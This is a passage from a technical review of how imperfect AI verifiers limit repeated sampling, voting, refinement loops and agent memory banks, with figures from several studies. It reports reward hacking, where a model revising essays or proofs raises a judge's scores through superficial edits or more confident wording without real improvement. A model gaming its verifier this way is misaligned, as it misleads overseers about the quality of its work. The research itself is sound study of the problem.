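| 10 | 40% | 18% | 34% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 19% | 52% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 19% | 70% | 5% |

When F is 0.2, ten attempts bring the success rate close to the highest that sampling can reach. The next ninety raise coverage from 40% to over 99% but raise success by only about one percentage point.

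When a system makes only one attempt at a problem, a verifier can only lower the share of problems solved, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to submit. Iyengar found that the share of issues software agents resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a language model checked one proposed fix per issue and the system submitted only the fixes the model rated above 0.5.

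The verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio T/F, so a stricter verifier that halves both rates leaves the ceiling unchanged, and approaching it takes about twice as many attempts. Strictness helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

The ceiling is very low for problems at the limit of the model's ability. If pass@1 is 0.1%, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but the fairly good verifier's ceiling is 0.45%. Problems like this account for much of the late growth in coverage, which explains why coverage rose so far above the success rate in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

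Repeated sampling is also a special case of the refinement loop that stops at the first acceptance. A fresh attempt does not depend on the rejected answer, so it is correct with probability p whether that answer was right or wrong, and the repair rate r and the keep rate k both equal p. At a pass@1 of 10%, fresh attempts with the fairly good verifier level off at 33%. In the earlier example with k = 0.7, refinement reached 49% when r was 0.2 and 16% when r was 0.02. Revision therefore works better than sampling if the generator repairs rejected answers much more often than it solves the problem from scratch, and worse if it seldom repairs them.

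Lu and colleagues checked whether a ceiling computed from single verdicts predicts what resampling achieves. They paired 12 models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers. Each generator made up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last answer stood. The predicted verifier gain agreed well with the measured gain, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. The formula implies this difference, because the success rate takes several attempts to approach the ceiling.

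Adding a second generator helps less than it might, because models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have gained if their failures had been independent.

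### Submitting the highest-scoring answer

Many verifiers return a score, and the system can submit the highest-scoring answer. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the verifier's precision at the very top of its score range, which is the fraction of answers scoring there that are correct. With enough attempts, some answers will score that high, so how well the verifier separates middling answers no longer matters.

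Suppose a verifier scores answers from 0 to 10, and gives at least 7 to 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If pass@1 is 5%, the accuracy of choosing at random among answers that score at least 7 levels off at 19% as more samples are drawn. If 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones score 10, submitting the highest-scoring answer raises that limit to 61%. But if 10% of wrong answers score 10, the limit is 14%, which is worse than choosing at random among answers that score at least 7.

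Iyengar observed both outcomes with the same scorer, which combines the judgements of many models. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer out of 4 to 64 was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when answers were selected by accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single verdict per answer.

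Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, had already expressed this limit in terms of the ROC curve, which plots T against F as the threshold for acceptance loosens from accepting nothing to accepting everything. They prove that for a given problem, success depends on nothing but pass@1 and the shape of this curve. The result holds both for submitting the best of N answers and for resampling until an answer reaches a set score. If m is the slope of the curve at its starting point, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes, both methods approach

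limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This is the precision ceiling with T/F measured at the strictest thresholds. The limit is 100% if some threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones.

The area under the curve, the usual summary of a scoring verifier, is a poor guide to this limit. It determines the gain from a second attempt, which is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area. If p is 5% and A is 0.85, the gain is 3.3 percentage points. With many attempts, only the start of the curve matters, and two verifiers with equal areas can differ greatly there.

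For the same reason, accuracy with a few attempts is a poor guide to accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that whatever accuracy someone has measured up to a given number of attempts, nearly the same figures could come from a verifier with which accuracy later rises to 100% or from one with which it later falls to zero. Accuracy can fall only if the verifier's accepted answers become less reliable as the threshold gets stricter, as with the verifier that gave a 10 to too many wrong answers. Without that defect, accuracy may still stop rising at any point.

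They tested the theory by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a small set of grade-school problems, estimating each verifier's curve and predicting how selection would scale. The predictions were close to the results. On one problem, best-of-N gave nearly the same accuracy with every verifier up to three attempts, but accuracy differed between verifiers after that. Over the full grade-school test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers when the generator made few attempts, but not when it made more. The problems are easy by current standards, but the proofs don't depend on difficulty.

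### Weak generators with many attempts

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect verifier can prevent a cheap model from replacing an expensive one, however many attempts the cheap model makes. The hope that more attempts would be enough came from Brown and colleagues, who found that weaker models, given enough attempts, produced at least one correct answer to more problems than GPT-4o solved in a single attempt.

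The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, with the original tests as the verifier. Much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, were used to check which programs were correct. However many samples a weak model draws, its accuracy is limited to the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so more samples could never bring them up to GPT-4o's level. One wrong program that passed turned decimal numbers into whole ones, and another failed on an empty list, because the original tests covered neither case.

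Stroebl and colleagues also report that weaker models have higher false positive rates, mostly measured as the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar later measured F, the share of wrong programs that pass. Over 17 models on HumanEval, F under the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings seem contradictory because they use different measures, although Iyengar presents the later one as a replication.

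Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and every correct program passes. With F at 1.5%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong. With F at 31%, only about 5% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, which fits the earlier evidence on wrong answers without visible flaws, but its accepted answers are still more likely to be correct.

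For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar found that the higher F comes largely from where the threshold is set. In the study, 19 reward models scored MATH-500 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With one fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 still accepting more. The reward models had scored the stronger model's answers higher, right and wrong alike, without losing their ability to separate the two. The comparison covers only two generators from one family. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy there is better tests.

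So far, a wrong submission has counted as no worse than submitting nothing. On that assumption, extra attempts never lower success when the system picks at random among accepted answers. Stroebl and colleagues drop the assumption, since a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than a missing program. They gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they tested, and when the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

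At a cost ratio of 4, submitting an accepted answer breaks even when it has an 80% chance of being right. With the fairly good verifier, whose T/F is 4.5, accepted answers exceed that chance only on problems with a pass@1 above 47%. On harder problems, any submission loses value on average.

Further attempts go disproportionately to those harder problems. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks with a pass@1 of 90%, 50 hard ones with a pass@1 of 2%, and a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The first round of attempts yields 46 correct submissions and about 5 wrong ones. Nearly all the easy tasks are then finished, so a second attempt at the rest adds about 5 correct submissions and 4 wrong ones. If one wrong submission cancels out the benefit of four correct ones (a cost ratio of 4), the first round is a net gain and the second is a net loss. Stroebl and colleagues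 saw the same change in their data, but it was much steeper for Llama-3.1-70B than for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain why.

A stronger model could serve as the verifier, but it might do better to answer the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found this for questions about videos. When reading the candidate answers added nothing to the verifier's own ability, having it answer the question directly was more efficient and more accurate than having it choose among them. Selection was worthwhile only when a simple vote had not already captured what the candidates offered, and when the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and came from a different model family.

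### More verdicts on each answer

Extra computation can also be used to check each answer several times. But a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too. Repeated checks therefore help less than in the earlier calculation with five required acceptances, which showed a large benefit because it assumed independent verdicts.

Iyengar models this by giving every answer its own probability that a single call will accept it. A majority vote over many calls exaggerates that probability. It turns anything above one half into near-certain acceptance and anything below one half into near-certain rejection. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates for one call and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. Voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

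Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

so votes do harm when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In an example from the paper, pass@1 is 40%, and the judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%. For 60% of the wrong answers, each call has a 75% chance of accepting the answer; for the rest, the chance is 5%. A single call therefore accepts correct answers at a rate of T = 0.9 and wrong answers at a rate of F = 0.47, which gives a ceiling of 56%. Voting over many calls leaves T at 0.9 but raises F to 0.6, so the ceiling drops to 50%. A higher F does not always lower the ceiling, though. If each call instead had a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, voting would raise T from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in F.

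To see which case real judges resemble, Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge. The table compares the majority verdict from nine calls with the verdict from one.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F, share of wrong answers accepted | 0.507 to 0.534, a factor of 1.05 | falls by a factor of 0.75 |
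| T, share of correct answers accepted | 0.931 to 0.955, a factor of 1.03 | rises by a factor of 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | about 0.72 either way | 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 answers, +3.3 with 16, +4.8 with 64 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking nine votes confirmed these errors and barely changed success. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems and rose enough on others to keep the average flat. On GPQA, the judges agreed less about wrong answers, so voting filtered many of them out and raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. Even so, when Iyengar assumed that a judge's call used as much compute as a new answer, always taking nine votes was never the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

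Even on GPQA, a forecast that applied the average T and F to every question predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the actual gains. The averages hid how the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty.

Buvanesh and colleagues found the same limit for repeated scoring. They considered pairs of answers to a problem, one right and one wrong, and let e be the chance that the scoring procedure ranks the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. This error splits into two parts:

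e = e² + e(1 − e)

They call e² the squared bias and e(1 − e) the variance. If the right answer has the higher average score, repeated scoring drives e towards 0 and both parts vanish. If the wrong answer has the higher average score, repeated scoring drives e towards 1, and the variance vanishes because the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

They measured the bias and variance of the ranking error with two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, which judged 128 of their own answers to each problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. More scoring generally reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then began to level off. Extrapolating these trends, they estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Selection accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

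Scoring answers one at a time causes part of the difficulty. When the models scored random groups of four answers together, accuracy on mathematics and puzzles peaked 2 to 7 points above the best alternative method. The 14.3-point figure already includes this improvement. On programming problems, the peak was about the same as before, and groups of eight increased the bias. Comparing answers doesn't help when the verifier consistently prefers the wrong one.

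Larger models have this problem too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among its own eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved. The model compared summaries of the attempts, so details missing from the summaries may explain some of the gap.

More checking can even make a refinement loop worse. In the *TMAS* experiments, Wu and colleagues gave the 30-billion-parameter model 0, 4, 8 or 16 verification passes per solution. Accuracy on both the olympiad and the HLE problems was lowest with no verification and highest with eight passes. Sixteen passes brought no benefit over eight and lowered accuracy in some cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra passes add redundant or inconsistent feedback, but they did not test this. Their system uses another prompt to condense all the critiques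 into one summary for the generator, rather than having the passes vote on an answer, so a few unfounded complaints among sixteen could mislead the next revision even if most of the verdicts were right. With only 50 and 100 problems in the two sets, the drop from eight to sixteen could also be chance.

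## How wrong verdicts spread through memory banks

In a plain verify-refine loop, a wrong verdict affects only the answer it judges and that answer's later revisions. A memory bank stores lessons and intermediate results for later attempts to read, so a wrong verdict can affect those attempts too. If the verifier approves a false lemma in one solution, the system may pass that lemma to every other solution of the same problem. Agents that keep one bank for many tasks can also carry false lemmas into other problems. Correct verdicts spread in the same way, which is why systems use a bank.

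### How TMAS turns verdicts into memory

TMAS, the system whose verifier gave its highest scores to problems the model never solved, keeps two banks for each problem. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, one round has six steps:

1. The generator writes eight solutions in parallel.
2. The verifier checks each solution eight times, writing an evaluation and a score each time.
3. A summary prompt condenses the eight evaluations into one account of which steps hold and which fail.
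4. Another prompt updates the experience bank. This bank holds "verified anchors", which are intermediate results that the verifier confirmed, and pitfalls, which are specific errors that it identified.
5. A further prompt adds the overall strategy of each solution to the guideline bank, unless the bank already lists it.
6. In the next round, each new solution has an 80% chance of drawing on the previous solutions, their summaries and the experience bank. Otherwise it draws on the guideline bank alone, with instructions to try something different.

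After 20 rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring solution. The same model plays every role and is called 82 times per round, or about 1,640 times per problem.

An anchor must be non-trivial, useful to later attempts and explicitly confirmed by the verifier. A step should not enter the bank if the verification passes disagree about it. Under the update prompt, the model aims for 20 to 35 entries and must delete any that a later summary shows to be wrong.

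### False premises and forbidden strategies

When the verifier accepts a wrong result, a false premise can enter the experience bank as an "anchor." Later attempts receive the anchors with instructions to use them as premises and "Do NOT re-prove them." If a false anchor enters after the first round and stays, about 122 of the remaining 152 attempts will receive it. Without shared memory, the same mistake would affect only one of the eight parallel lines of revision.

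Even a low error rate adds up over a whole bank. Suppose 80% of the intermediate results in a set of solutions are true, and the verifier accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, about 95% of the accepted results are true. If the errors are independent, a bank that stores 15 accepted results as anchors has only a 44% chance of containing no false ones. Requiring several passes to agree helps only to a limited extent, since repeated verdicts often share the same mistake. However, a false anchor harms only the solutions that rely on it.

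TMAS has some protection against false anchors. Attempts given only the guideline bank are not exposed to them, and a round of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one such attempt. If that attempt contradicts a false anchor and the verifier judges the attempt correct, the next update can delete the anchor. The verifier may also mark down a solution that uses an anchor without proof, because it does not see the bank and is instructed not to give full marks to solutions that cite unproved results. But it would treat true anchors the same way, so the conflicting instructions could also lower the scores of correct solutions.

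A false rejection can cause a sound step to be recorded as a pitfall, which the model is prompted to "strictly avoid" in later attempts. In the earlier problem about two bags of balls, GPT-4o miscounted and rejected the correct answer. If that criticism were stored in an experience bank, the model would be instructed to avoid the correct count in later attempts.

The guideline bank can discourage a whole strategy, and its entries are permanent. It records every solution's strategy, whatever the score, but attempts that use the bank get a prompt saying that the verifier found all these approaches insufficient. The list therefore includes sound strategies that failed because of one slip, as well as the strategies behind correct solutions. The discouragement is fairly mild, since the prompt allows a similar approach with different intermediate steps, and it applies to only about a fifth of attempts.

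### What a bank can gain

Despite these risks, TMAS did better than the loops without a bank. After 20 rounds, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 40.5% on the 50 olympiad problems with TMAS and 31.1% with verify-refine. On the HLE questions, it scored 35.4% with TMAS and 30.4% with verify-refine. However, TMAS used about five times as many model calls, mostly because it checked every solution eight times.

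An ablation gives a fairer comparison, because it removes the banks but keeps the repeated verification. On the olympiad problems, accuracy in round 11 was 37.8% with both banks, 35.8% without the guideline bank and 33.2% with neither. Chance can produce a 4.6-point gap like the one between both and neither on 50 problems. In round 0, when the banks were still empty, the full system led the version without guidelines by the same amount. The full system also led the version with neither bank in every round, by as much as 8 points in round 4. This suggests a real benefit, although the rounds are not separate tests because each builds on the last.

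The 4-billion-parameter model gained less from additional rounds than the 30B model. Its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 5.7% to 16.3% by round 5, but only to 17.1% by the end. Over the same later rounds, the 30B model went from 32.6% to 40.5%. Wu and colleagues warn that when a problem is too hard for both generator and verifier, the banks may accumulate less reliable entries and additional rounds may help little. The smaller model's plateau fits that warning, but a low repair rate could also explain it.

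One HLE problem shows how a bank can help. The task is to count the ways to cover a board 2 squares high and 4 wide with 2×1, 2×2 and 2×4 tiles. The model kept assuming that a 2×1 tile can only stand upright. Under that assumption, a 2×2 block has two tilings and the whole board has six. But two 2×1 tiles can also lie flat, one above the other, so a 2×2 block has three tilings. If a(n) is the number of tilings of a board n squares wide, the correct rule is

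a(n) = a(n − 1) + 2a(n − 2) + a(n − 4)

With a(3) = 5, a(2) = 3 and a(0) = 1, the answer is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12.

In round 5, one of the eight solutions found the flat placement and answered 12. The experience bank then stored the three tilings of the 2×2 block as an anchor and the upright-only assumption as a pitfall. Four of the eight solutions were correct in round 10 and seven in round 11, while the eighth kept hitting the output length limit. Without the experience bank, all eight were wrong in every round that Wu and colleagues list, and by round 19 the model was stating that a flat tile was not allowed.

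The bank helped because one attempt found the right answer and the verifier recognised it. Both events become less likely near the model's capability limit. If pass@1 is 1%, 160 independent attempts have an 80% chance of including at least one correct solution. But the fairly good verifier from the earlier examples would accept about 22 wrong solutions for every correct one, and any of them could supply anchors.

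The tiling problem was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can draw the three tilings of a 2×2 block in a few seconds. If the verifier had accepted the solutions that answered 6, the memory bank could have stored "two tilings" as an anchor, with an instruction not to re-prove it in later attempts.

### Mislabelled lessons in web agents

Agents that work through a long series of tasks often keep one memory for all of them. In ReasoningBank, a language model judges whether each finished task succeeded, and the system writes a few short lessons labelled with that verdict. On each later task, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran this system on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and compared the judge's labels with the benchmark's own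 checks.

The table shows how often the labels were wrong. The last three columns follow from the study's counts. T is the share of successful runs the judge accepted, and F is the share of failed runs it accepted.

| Tasks and model | "Successes" that had failed | "Failures" that had succeeded | T | F | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.9% | 40.7% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
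| Shopping, GPT-5.4-mini | 59.5% | 18.4% | 0.55 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Reddit, Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2% | 25.3% | 0.54 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| Reddit, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 17.4% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Site administration, Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 40.4% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| Site administration, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.1% | 25.2% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.1 |

On shopping tasks, the judge for Gemini 3 Flash barely separated successful runs from failed ones. The agent succeeded on about 44% of these tasks, and only 47% of the runs the judge accepted were real successes.

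Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the errors to missing evidence. The judge reads the agent's reasoning and final response, sometimes with a snapshot of the last page, but not the pages the agent visited along the way, so it can't tell whether the agent found a reported price on the site or made it up. A stronger model would lack the same evidence. Showing the judge every page could take hundreds of thousands of tokens per verdict, more than the agent used.

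Two other memory systems had related faults. Agent Workflow Memory writes reusable procedures from runs that the judge approves, and about half of its procedures for shopping tasks came from failed runs. Agent Skill Induction stores short programs and tests each one by having the agent use it at the start of a task. If the program fails, the agent can still finish the task by other means. The system then stores the broken program because it treats the verdict on the task, which may be correct, as a verdict on the program. With GPT-5.4-mini on shopping tasks, 72% of the programs failed at the first step, and the system accepted just over half of those that failed.

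A failed run mislabelled as a success can still contain good advice, such as where to find an order history, and ReasoningBank deliberately learns from failures as well as successes. The results also do not show that mislabelling determined how well the memory worked. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of ten steps, ReasoningBank trailed a plain agent by more on Reddit tasks, where the labels were best (39.9% against 45.3%), than on shopping tasks, where they were worst (45.5% against 45.8%). The two agents used different prompts and sampling settings, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

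A sound lesson can also do harm when it doesn't suit the task. Asked for the five best-selling products of 2023, an agent retrieved a lesson about handling ties and got the fourth and fifth products wrong. The plain agent answered correctly from the same report. Agents rarely ignored the lessons they retrieved. Gemini referred to at least one stored lesson in more than 95% of its runs, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in more than 75%.

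A memory bank can also use more tokens without raising the success rate. With Gemini 3 Flash, a plain agent allowed 15 steps and given shorter page descriptions succeeded on 44.8% of tasks across four websites, using about 74,000 tokens per task. ReasoningBank succeeded on 39.3% and used about 83,000. The two tied on a set of office-software tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues note that these tasks seldom require information from earlier ones, so memory could help more on other kinds of tasks.

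### How stored errors reproduce

An entry can affect what the bank stores later as well as the next attempt. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store whole past runs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned the path of a car, and a third classified network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. If the agent copied a mistake and the system stored the result, the bank then held two copies of the mistake.

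The study measured the damage by running the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replacing each stored path with the correct one. When the memory stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, the agent fell further and further behind this error-free version. When the memory stored only runs close enough to the correct path, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than the error-free version.

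Deleting a bad entry may not remove its effects. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule and leaves a record of the run. The system later draws lessons from that record, and a new lesson can repeat the fault even if the original rule is gone.

Wang and colleagues have limited direct evidence for the cycle. They flagged a stored lesson if runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But some lessons may be retrieved mainly on hard tasks, which would give both the old lesson and the new one low success rates even if no error passed between them. The researchers therefore treat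 the result as an association consistent with error reproduction.

A lesson can be wrong even when the verdict on the run is right. A good decision sometimes fails through bad luck, and the lesson may advise against it, as it would after a false rejection. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented tasks, each with a choice between two tools. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The experiment assigned the outcome of one more run, and a model wrote a lesson about that run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full record and the latest result, and chose a tool.

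After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time with the new lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. The better tool still had the better record, and the lesson contained no new observation. Most of the effect came from tasks whose descriptions didn't specify that failures were independent, where it was reasonable to infer that the tool might have developed a fault. A smaller effect remained when the description ruled this out.

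After such a lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, there was no detectable effect on average. But the models could consult a reliable record of past runs, which many memory banks do not provide, and each read only one lesson.

### Which safeguards worked

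The most direct safeguard is to store fewer mistakes. Xiong and colleagues compared several storage rules for their three agents, all starting from the same small memory. Some versions also deleted a record once the agent had used it at least five times with poor average results. The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent succeeded.

| What the memory keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
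|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion after poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Runs that pass a check against the reference | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion after poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The rows that use reference answers show how much nearly correct verdicts would help, but an agent that had those answers would not need to solve the tasks.

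Storing only the runs that a language model approved worked better than storing every run, but for the driving agent it was worse than adding nothing. The health-records result shows that a contaminated memory can still be useful. That agent's "verdict" was its own signal that it had finished. It added 1,781 runs to memory but answered about 750 tasks correctly, so at least 58% of the added runs were wrong. It was still nearly twice as accurate as it was with a fixed memory. The agent retrieved four examples at a time, while the driving agent retrieved one, so correct examples may have compensated for wrong ones.

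Deleting records based on the results of later runs that used them helped all three agents when those results were checked against reference answers. When a language model judged the results, deletion barely helped one agent and hurt the other two. A weak judge makes it hard to tell good records from bad ones. If the judge approves successful runs at rate T and failed runs at rate F, it approves runs that succeed at rate q at an overall rate of F + (T − F)q. Suppose runs succeed 60% of the time with a good record and 20% with a bad one. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, their approval rates differ by 28 percentage points. With the rates of ReasoningBank's judge on Gemini's shopping tasks, they differ by less than 3 points, and telling the records apart reliably would take thousands of uses, far more than five.

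Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieves is safer, because the decision doesn't depend on a verdict. This removed 60% to 85% of the memories and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But it doesn't specifically protect against wrong entries that the agent uses often.

Wu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train the 4B model to use its banks better, though not to judge whether an entry was true. The model earned the largest bonus for correct answers written with the experience bank on problems it seldom solved without it. Its accuracy on HLE reached 28.2% by the last round, while a version trained only to answer correctly peaked at 24.4% in round 11 and fell to 21.8%. On the olympiad problems, though, the two versions finished within a point of each other.

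A more radical safeguard is to keep only records of runs and their outcomes. Wang and colleagues' proposed system, Anti-Persistence, writes guidance for each task from similar past runs, then discards it. It can also give the agent the past runs directly, and it chooses between these options based on what worked on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the system with an otherwise similar version that stored the guidance, on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

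| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

For Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance removed nearly all the benefit of memory. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, stored guidance still helped a great deal, and discarding it added a few more points. The simulated environments supplied the outcomes, so mistaken verdicts on the runs are unlikely to explain the difference. Guidance that suited one task may have been wrong for the next. This may matter less in TMAS because its anchors concern a single problem, and a lemma that is true in one attempt is true in all of them.

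Pruning stored lessons did less well in the same study. Wang and colleagues adapted a system called AutoRefine. Every second round, their version removed the least useful fifth of the lessons it had used at least three times. It did better than plain storage in two of nine settings, equally well in one and worse in six. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so pruning may not explain the worse results.

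Better instructions for writing lessons can also limit the damage from bad luck. Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge a decision only by the information the agent had beforehand. After a chance failure, agents then chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time, down from 11.6%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and letting the model answer that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4, which still chose the worse tool at least 15% of the time. The experiment did not test whether these instructions would make a model slower to respond when a tool has really stopped working.

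## How to recognise a stall and decide when to stop

When a loop stalls, the verifier's scores usually keep rising after accuracy has levelled off, with or without a memory bank. Because the scores alone suggest steady progress, detecting the stall requires a measurement that doesn't come from the verifier.

### Why scores rise while accuracy does not

Repeated checking is enough to cause this. Suppose a loop rewrites a wrong answer until the verifier accepts it, every new version is also wrong, and the verifier's errors are independent from one version to the next. The chance that some version passes within R rounds is

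1 − (1 − F)^R

With F at 0.2, a wrong answer has an 89% chance of passing within ten rounds. Even with F at 0.05, the chance is 40% within ten rounds and 64% within twenty. The share of accepted answers grows every round even though no answer has improved.

Revision also moves answers towards what the verifier accepts, because the generator revises them in response to the verifier's critique. The generator can often address the critique without fixing the mistake, for example by stating a doubtful step more confidently. F then rises from round to round, and wrong answers pass sooner than the formula predicts. If the verifier detects the same mistake in every version, wrong answers pass later than predicted or never.

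*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated score inflation with 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three people also scored each version using the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions from the same run.

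With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising. On the rest of the rubric, which covered depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

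In one sample run, small edits were enough to raise a score. After feedback calling for deeper reflection, the author added two general sentences about leadership to the end of the essay and some stronger adjectives to the opening, and the judge's depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its detail score from 9 to 7.

Jane Pan and colleagues call their study the first to show a judge's scores diverging from human scores when both follow the same criteria. In related work from about the same time, Alexander Pan and others had found that tweets became more toxic as a model revised them for engagement. Wenda Xu and others had found, mostly through comparisons with reference answers, that models increasingly overrated their own revised text.

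The inflation in the essay study depended on which earlier drafts and comments the judge was given. When a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without any of them, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

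A judge without that history can still inflate its scores in mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier saw only the problem and the latest solution. They plotted its average score and the accuracy for each round, on problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts or never. With the untrained verifier, scores rose while accuracy stagnated. Rescoring with a fresh copy of the model takes little compute, but it checks for only one cause of inflation. It can't reveal mistakes that the model would miss even without the history.

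### Measuring a stall on problems with known answers

The same plot works as a test for any loop, given a sample of problems whose reference answers are hidden from both the generator and the verifier. If the score rises by several points over five rounds and accuracy doesn't move, the score has stopped measuring progress.

But the plot doesn't show the cause, because even a fairly good verifier will accept more and more answers if the generator repairs nothing. The table compares two loops that stop at the first acceptance. Both start with 10% of answers correct and use the verifier from the earlier examples, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2. Revision never changes whether an answer is right in one loop, while the other has a repair rate of 0.2 and a keep rate of 0.7, as before.

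| Rounds | No repairs: share accepted | No repairs: accuracy | No repairs: accepted answers that are correct | Repairs: share accepted | Repairs: accuracy | Repairs: accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 10% | 33% | 27% | 24% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 10% | 14% | 87% | 45% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 11% | 99% | 49% | 49% |

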